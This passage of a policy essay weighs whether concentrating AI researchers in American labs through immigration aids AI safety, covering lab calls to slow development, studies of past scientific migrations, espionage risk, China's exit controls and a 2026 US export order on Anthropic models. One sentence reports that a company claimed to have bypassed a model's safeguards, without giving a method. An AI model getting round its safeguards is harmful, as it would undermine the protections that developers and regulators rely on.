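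In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the labs to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that the heads of two competitors supported the call, Altman of OpenAI and Musk of SpaceX, which now also develops AI.

These calls support the argument. The heads of several leading labs say they want to slow down, and one government has authority over all of their companies. A letter from so many senior staff was also easier to organize because they work for a few firms, many of them in the same city.

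But the signers, who work in the first and second American labs, don't think a lab will voluntarily use its lead to slow down. They describe the problem of the second American lab when they write that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment beside the letter that no individual actor is willing to stop alone.

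The letter's signers also do not treat American law as enough. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development. If they thought the US lead over China was long enough to let the US slow down on its own, they could have asked for domestic rules alone.

Amodei's next proposal does rely on domestic law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for American legislation and lists steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. US labs with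 a lead of some months could wait once and stay ahead, but several waits in a row might use up the lead unless Chinese labs slowed down too.

Congress had passed no such law by early December. That was only four months after the employees' letter, so it may still pass one. Concentration in US labs spares Washington from having to negotiate with Beijing, but US politicians still have to agree among themselves, and a lead measured in months can run out while legislators are debating how to use it.

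Regulators' power over labs also depends less on where researchers live than the argument assumes. The European Union has some power over American labs because they do business in Europe. But it can mainly fine them or threaten their sales there, whereas the American government could forbid a training run in California.

### Who would hold the power

A government strong enough to stop every frontier lab could also take the technology for itself. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* describes an extreme version of this risk, in which a dictator takes over the country where most of the talent has gathered, which could lead to a lasting totalitarian world government.

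The essay replies that talented people prefer to live in free countries and that a tyrant would have to stop them from leaving. It adds that copying is easier than inventing, so other countries would catch up. It also argues that the best jobs were not all in one country, since DeepMind was in Britain, but this reply is weak because DeepMind already belonged to an American company.

The other replies are a problem for the essay's own case. If researchers leave easily and rivals copy quickly, the lead won't last long enough to help safety much either. Supporters could answer that restraint needs a lead of only months, while tyranny would need one of years. That may have been true of earlier technologies, but it is less convincing if AI starts to automate its own development, as the employees' letter warns, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

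A commenter on the essay similarly worried that nobody could correct a single dominant power that abused its position, whereas people can support the less abusive ones when several powers exist.

Karpf applies the objection to companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. In September Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, so rules that its chief executive helped to design could also protect its position. The objection is weaker against rules that give outsiders the power to inspect a lab and stop its work, which is roughly what Amodei proposed two months later.

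### Migrants in safety research

Supporters also argue that gathering talent in one place helps safety research directly. According to the 2017 essay, people who work near each other exchange ideas about safety as well as capabilities, and both OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams.

Migrants hold some of the most senior safety jobs at American companies. Among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, grew up in Romania. Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, is German, and Chris Olah, who leads its research on the internal workings of models, is Canadian. These are prominent examples, so they don't show what share of senior safety staff are migrants.

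Their careers also don't show what they would have done elsewhere. Leike worked on AI safety at DeepMind in London before moving to California, so his move did not add a safety researcher to the field. Such a move does not slow AI development in China, but it still helps if it gives the researcher better access to frontier models or more influence over the leading lab.

The 2024 proposal's extra green cards would give foreign safety staff more freedom to object, because their right to stay would no longer depend on their employer. Its security rules could reduce that freedom for Chinese citizens, because a researcher who came to learn how to control frontier models would need a government license to work on one.

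## The case that concentration speeds up and sharpens the race

People who oppose concentration on safety grounds expect it to bring dangerous AI sooner. They also doubt the American lead would last, because some researchers go home and some secrets leak. They expect China to respond to the loss of its scientists.

### Immigration policy as a brake

If researchers build AI faster in American hubs than they would elsewhere, keeping some of them out should slow AI development. The bluntest proposal is to end skilled immigration to the United States. A narrower one would keep the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, but bar its holders from working on AI. Supporters think this would be easier than restricting citizens, since H-1B holders already have fewer rights and depend more on their employers.

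Some advocates of open immigration agree that concentrating talent speeds up AI progress. *High skilled immigration and international students are good for the U.S.*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, argues that hubs such as Silicon Valley help talented people find each other and that new hubs would take time to become as advanced. Keeping migrants out would therefore slow AI worldwide. The article presents this as a harm, but someone afraid of advanced AI might see it as a benefit.

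A ban on AI work would be hard to enforce. Even a simple regression can count as machine learning, and economists run regressions routinely. An economist whose visa bars AI work could still help a technology company earn money that it then spends on AI. The ban would also apply to foreign safety researchers unless officials could distinguish their work from capabilities research, and the two overlap.

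Another idea is to draw Chinese researchers to third countries, which might slow Chinese labs without speeding up American ones. A suitable country needs an AI industry strong enough to attract researchers, but not so strong that it defeats the purpose. It must also welcome Chinese immigrants and be able to change its visa rules. Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore are plausible candidates. But some of the people who moved to Toronto or Zurich would otherwise have gone to California. Losing them would slow American labs and shorten their lead over China, so the plan appeals mainly to people who think extra time matters more than the lead.

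American companies can also hire in those countries. Glennon (2023), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied how American multinationals responded when they couldn't get enough H-1B visas. The yearly cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and in some later years so many firms applied that the government held a lottery. Glennon used both events to compare firms that lost access to many foreign workers with firms that lost few. The firms short of visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in China, India and Canada. On average, they added somewhat less than half a job abroad for each visa refused, and the most international firms added about 0.9.

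A visa ban would move some of the work abroad rather than stop it. An office in Toronto still speeds up its American parent company's work, while an office in Beijing may also train people who later work for Chinese competitors. Frontier research is probably harder to move than the ordinary software work that many H-1B holders do, because labs want to keep their secrets in a few secure places.

### What earlier waves of scientists did

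Two well-studied migrations give different answers on whether newcomers speed up a field.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of the chemists among them moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in America, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a large increase. The increase came mostly from new inventors whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, as the inventors already there became no more productive.

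The second wave followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when more than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated and about a third of them settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet specialties to those whose research did not. Those facing the new competition published less, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for this lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output greatly increased.

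A likely reason for the difference is that mathematics departments had a limited number of jobs, so newcomers displaced others, whereas chemistry could absorb more inventors. Frontier labs have plenty of money to hire, so they are more like chemistry. But if they are short of computing power, a new researcher's experiments use chips that a colleague would have used, and the result may be more like mathematics.

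Neither study measures how much research sped up worldwide. The dismissed chemists would have had little chance to do research in Nazi Germany, so most of what they did in America was a gain for the world. But a Chinese AI researcher who stays home can work at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, so moving that person to San Francisco speeds up AI only by how much more they would achieve there.

### Do human researchers still set the pace?

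In both of those migrations, people did all the research. AI systems now do part of AI research, and the lab employees who asked in July 2026 for help with slowing down warned that AI may soon automate it.

As long as these systems need people to choose problems and check results, human researchers still affect the pace. They may even affect it more than before, because each newcomer can direct a large amount of machine work.

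That could reverse if AI becomes good enough to replace the newcomer. Progress would then depend much more on computing power, and neither a visa ban nor a recruitment drive would change it much. A doctoral student who arrives in 2027 would typically graduate around 2032. If AI can do the research by then, policies on foreign students will come too late to help either people who want to slow AI down or people who want to concentrate talent. Policies on researchers who are already working could still matter.

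### How a lead leaks away

Migration widens the American lead only if enough migrants stay. Someone who spends five years in an American frontier lab and then joins a Chinese competitor takes tacit knowledge with them. That may leave the lead smaller than if they had never left China.

With 87 stayers and ten returnees to China, the 2019 conference cohort shortened the lead only if the average returnee reduced it by more than 8.7 times as much as the average stayer extended it. At the 28% return rate that The Economist found among authors at the 2025 conference, the threshold would be about 2.6 times. Most returnees have never worked in a frontier lab, so they probably reduce the lead by much less than that, though a founder like Yang Zhilin could reduce it by more.

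Returning to China has also become more attractive. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are moving back. More Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities there than in Silicon Valley, according to CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Issuing more green cards would not keep people who leave for that reason.

Spying can shrink America's lead in AI even if no researchers move home. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* cites an estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year, which is longer than America's current lead in AI. Stealing an AI model also gives a thief more at once than stealing a bomb design, because the model is ready to run without the uranium and factories that a bomb requires.

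The 2024 proposal for concentration describes two models of how migration affects spying. In one, every migrant with access to secrets has the same small chance of passing them on. If that chance is one in a thousand, 1,000 such migrants create a 63% chance of at least one leak, and 2,000 create an 86% chance. In the other, a foreign intelligence service can run only a limited number of agents. If it can manage 20, it will run 20 whether the labs employ 1,000 of its citizens or 2,000, so extra migrants add no risk.

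The per-person model seems to fit small leaks better. As *Strategic High Skill Immigration* points out, a state can encourage many of its departing citizens, especially graduate students, to pass on minor details, and each detail may be worth more once the state has the others. The fixed-number model seems to fit the theft of a whole frontier AI model better, since one well-placed agent is enough and a hacker may not need an agent at all.

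A country can also lose scientists by trying to stop spies. The United States accused the Chinese-born rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist, kept him under house arrest for five years and sent him to China in 1955. He later led the Chinese missile program.

The 2024 proposal would use deemed-export rules to keep newcomers away from frontier secrets. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that controls on a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would apply only to those lab employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The proposal's extra green cards would therefore exempt many Chinese researchers from the licenses and background checks it relies on for security, and the government would need another way to screen them.

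### China's exit controls

China has long restricted foreign travel by executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. In 2026 it extended these limits to private AI companies. Some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad since earlier in the year, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg reporting. By late September, officials had told some executives in AI and semiconductors that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. The restrictions are not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether they cover the families of all restricted staff.

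Beijing has also acted against the sale of companies. In April it demanded that Meta undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. Meta has since begun to separate the two companies' operations and data. Buying a start-up usually brings its staff, so a sale like this can transfer a whole team at once.

A Chinese regulation that came into force on September 15 lets the state stop citizens from leaving the country if they have violated controls on technology imports and exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The state can also bar people who broke the law abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The approval system at Alibaba and DeepSeek, by contrast, covers staff who are not accused of any offence. But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore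 warned that the authorities can define such offences vaguely and change them easily, and that outsiders will learn how the rules work only from actual cases.

### American visa and access rules

The United States has mostly made it harder for foreign workers and students to come. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker abroad, under an order that was initially to last a year. Immigration officials later said that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who switched to an H-1B from another visa, which spared many graduates of American universities. The administration also proposed to limit foreign students' stays to four years at a time, less than most American doctorates take. A frontier lab can easily afford the $100,000 fee for a researcher it wants, but a small nonprofit that works on AI safety may not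 be able to.

These rules were not written with AI researchers in mind. American visa policy has largely treated them as ordinary immigrants, whereas China now treats its own AI researchers as strategic assets. According to Lawfare, the U.S. administration has not made AI talent a priority of its immigration policy and has talked more about the electricians and other workers who build data centers.

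In June 2026 the US government briefly treated foreign researchers as a security risk. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week but limited access to the stronger Mythos 5. The order covered foreign people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

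A government official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and Anthropic declined to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government's stated reason had nothing to do with talent, and the order denied access to foreign staff along with other foreigners.

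The effect on them could still have been serious. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and in the long run would make it very difficult for frontier labs to hire foreigners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26, but its letter did not mention Fable 5.

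Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department withdrew the order about three weeks after issuing it, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said neither model now needed a license, "including deemed export". Anthropic had made security commitments in return, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The department could try something similar again, since withdrawing the order did not settle whether it has these powers. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 pointed against treating remote use of software as an export. A foreign researcher deciding whether to join an American lab now has to consider that they might lose access to its models overnight.

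### Did concentration provoke the exit controls?

*Strategic High Skill Immigration* warned in 2017 that authoritarian countries might stop their citizens from leaving if democracies made it easier for skilled immigrants to become citizens. China has since introduced roughly this kind of control, even though the United States was making immigration harder and a growing share of Chinese-trained researchers already worked at home. If emigration alone explained the controls, China would have had more reason to introduce them years earlier.

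Other causes fit the timing better. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that Chinese labs had know-how worth guarding. The two countries have also accused each other of stealing the capabilities of AI models. The Manus sale showed how quickly an American company could buy a team with Chinese roots, although 黃 notes that no evidence directly links it to the travel limits. American labs' wealth may have contributed, because it lets them make offers like the one for Manus. So concentration was probably one of several causes, and easier immigration was not a cause.

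Whatever their cause, the controls weaken the case for concentration. Much of the safety benefit of migration was supposed to come from slowing Chinese labs, but offering green cards does little to attract researchers who can't get permission to leave China. The controls may also backfire. Bloomberg's analysis suggests that engineers may have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work at home and living abroad, and some who would have stayed may leave while they still can.

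### What stops crossing the border

Restrictions on short trips affect exchange as well as migration. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies describes the trend as segmentation. Elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the networks and money to cross borders, but students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs may move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said in June, before the reports that China was extending its travel limits to families. Since then, the elite's freedom to travel has also looked less secure, at least on the Chinese side.

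Papers, code and downloadable models can still cross the border, so closure would not stop Chinese labs from learning what American labs publish. But researchers would find it harder to learn how a foreign lab handles a worrying test result, or whom they could trust to discuss one. Contacts made abroad can take decades to become useful, as Yao's and Zhang's did, so keeping a student at home today might not affect safety dialogues until the 2040s. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, it matters more whether senior Chinese researchers who already have foreign contacts can get permission to travel.
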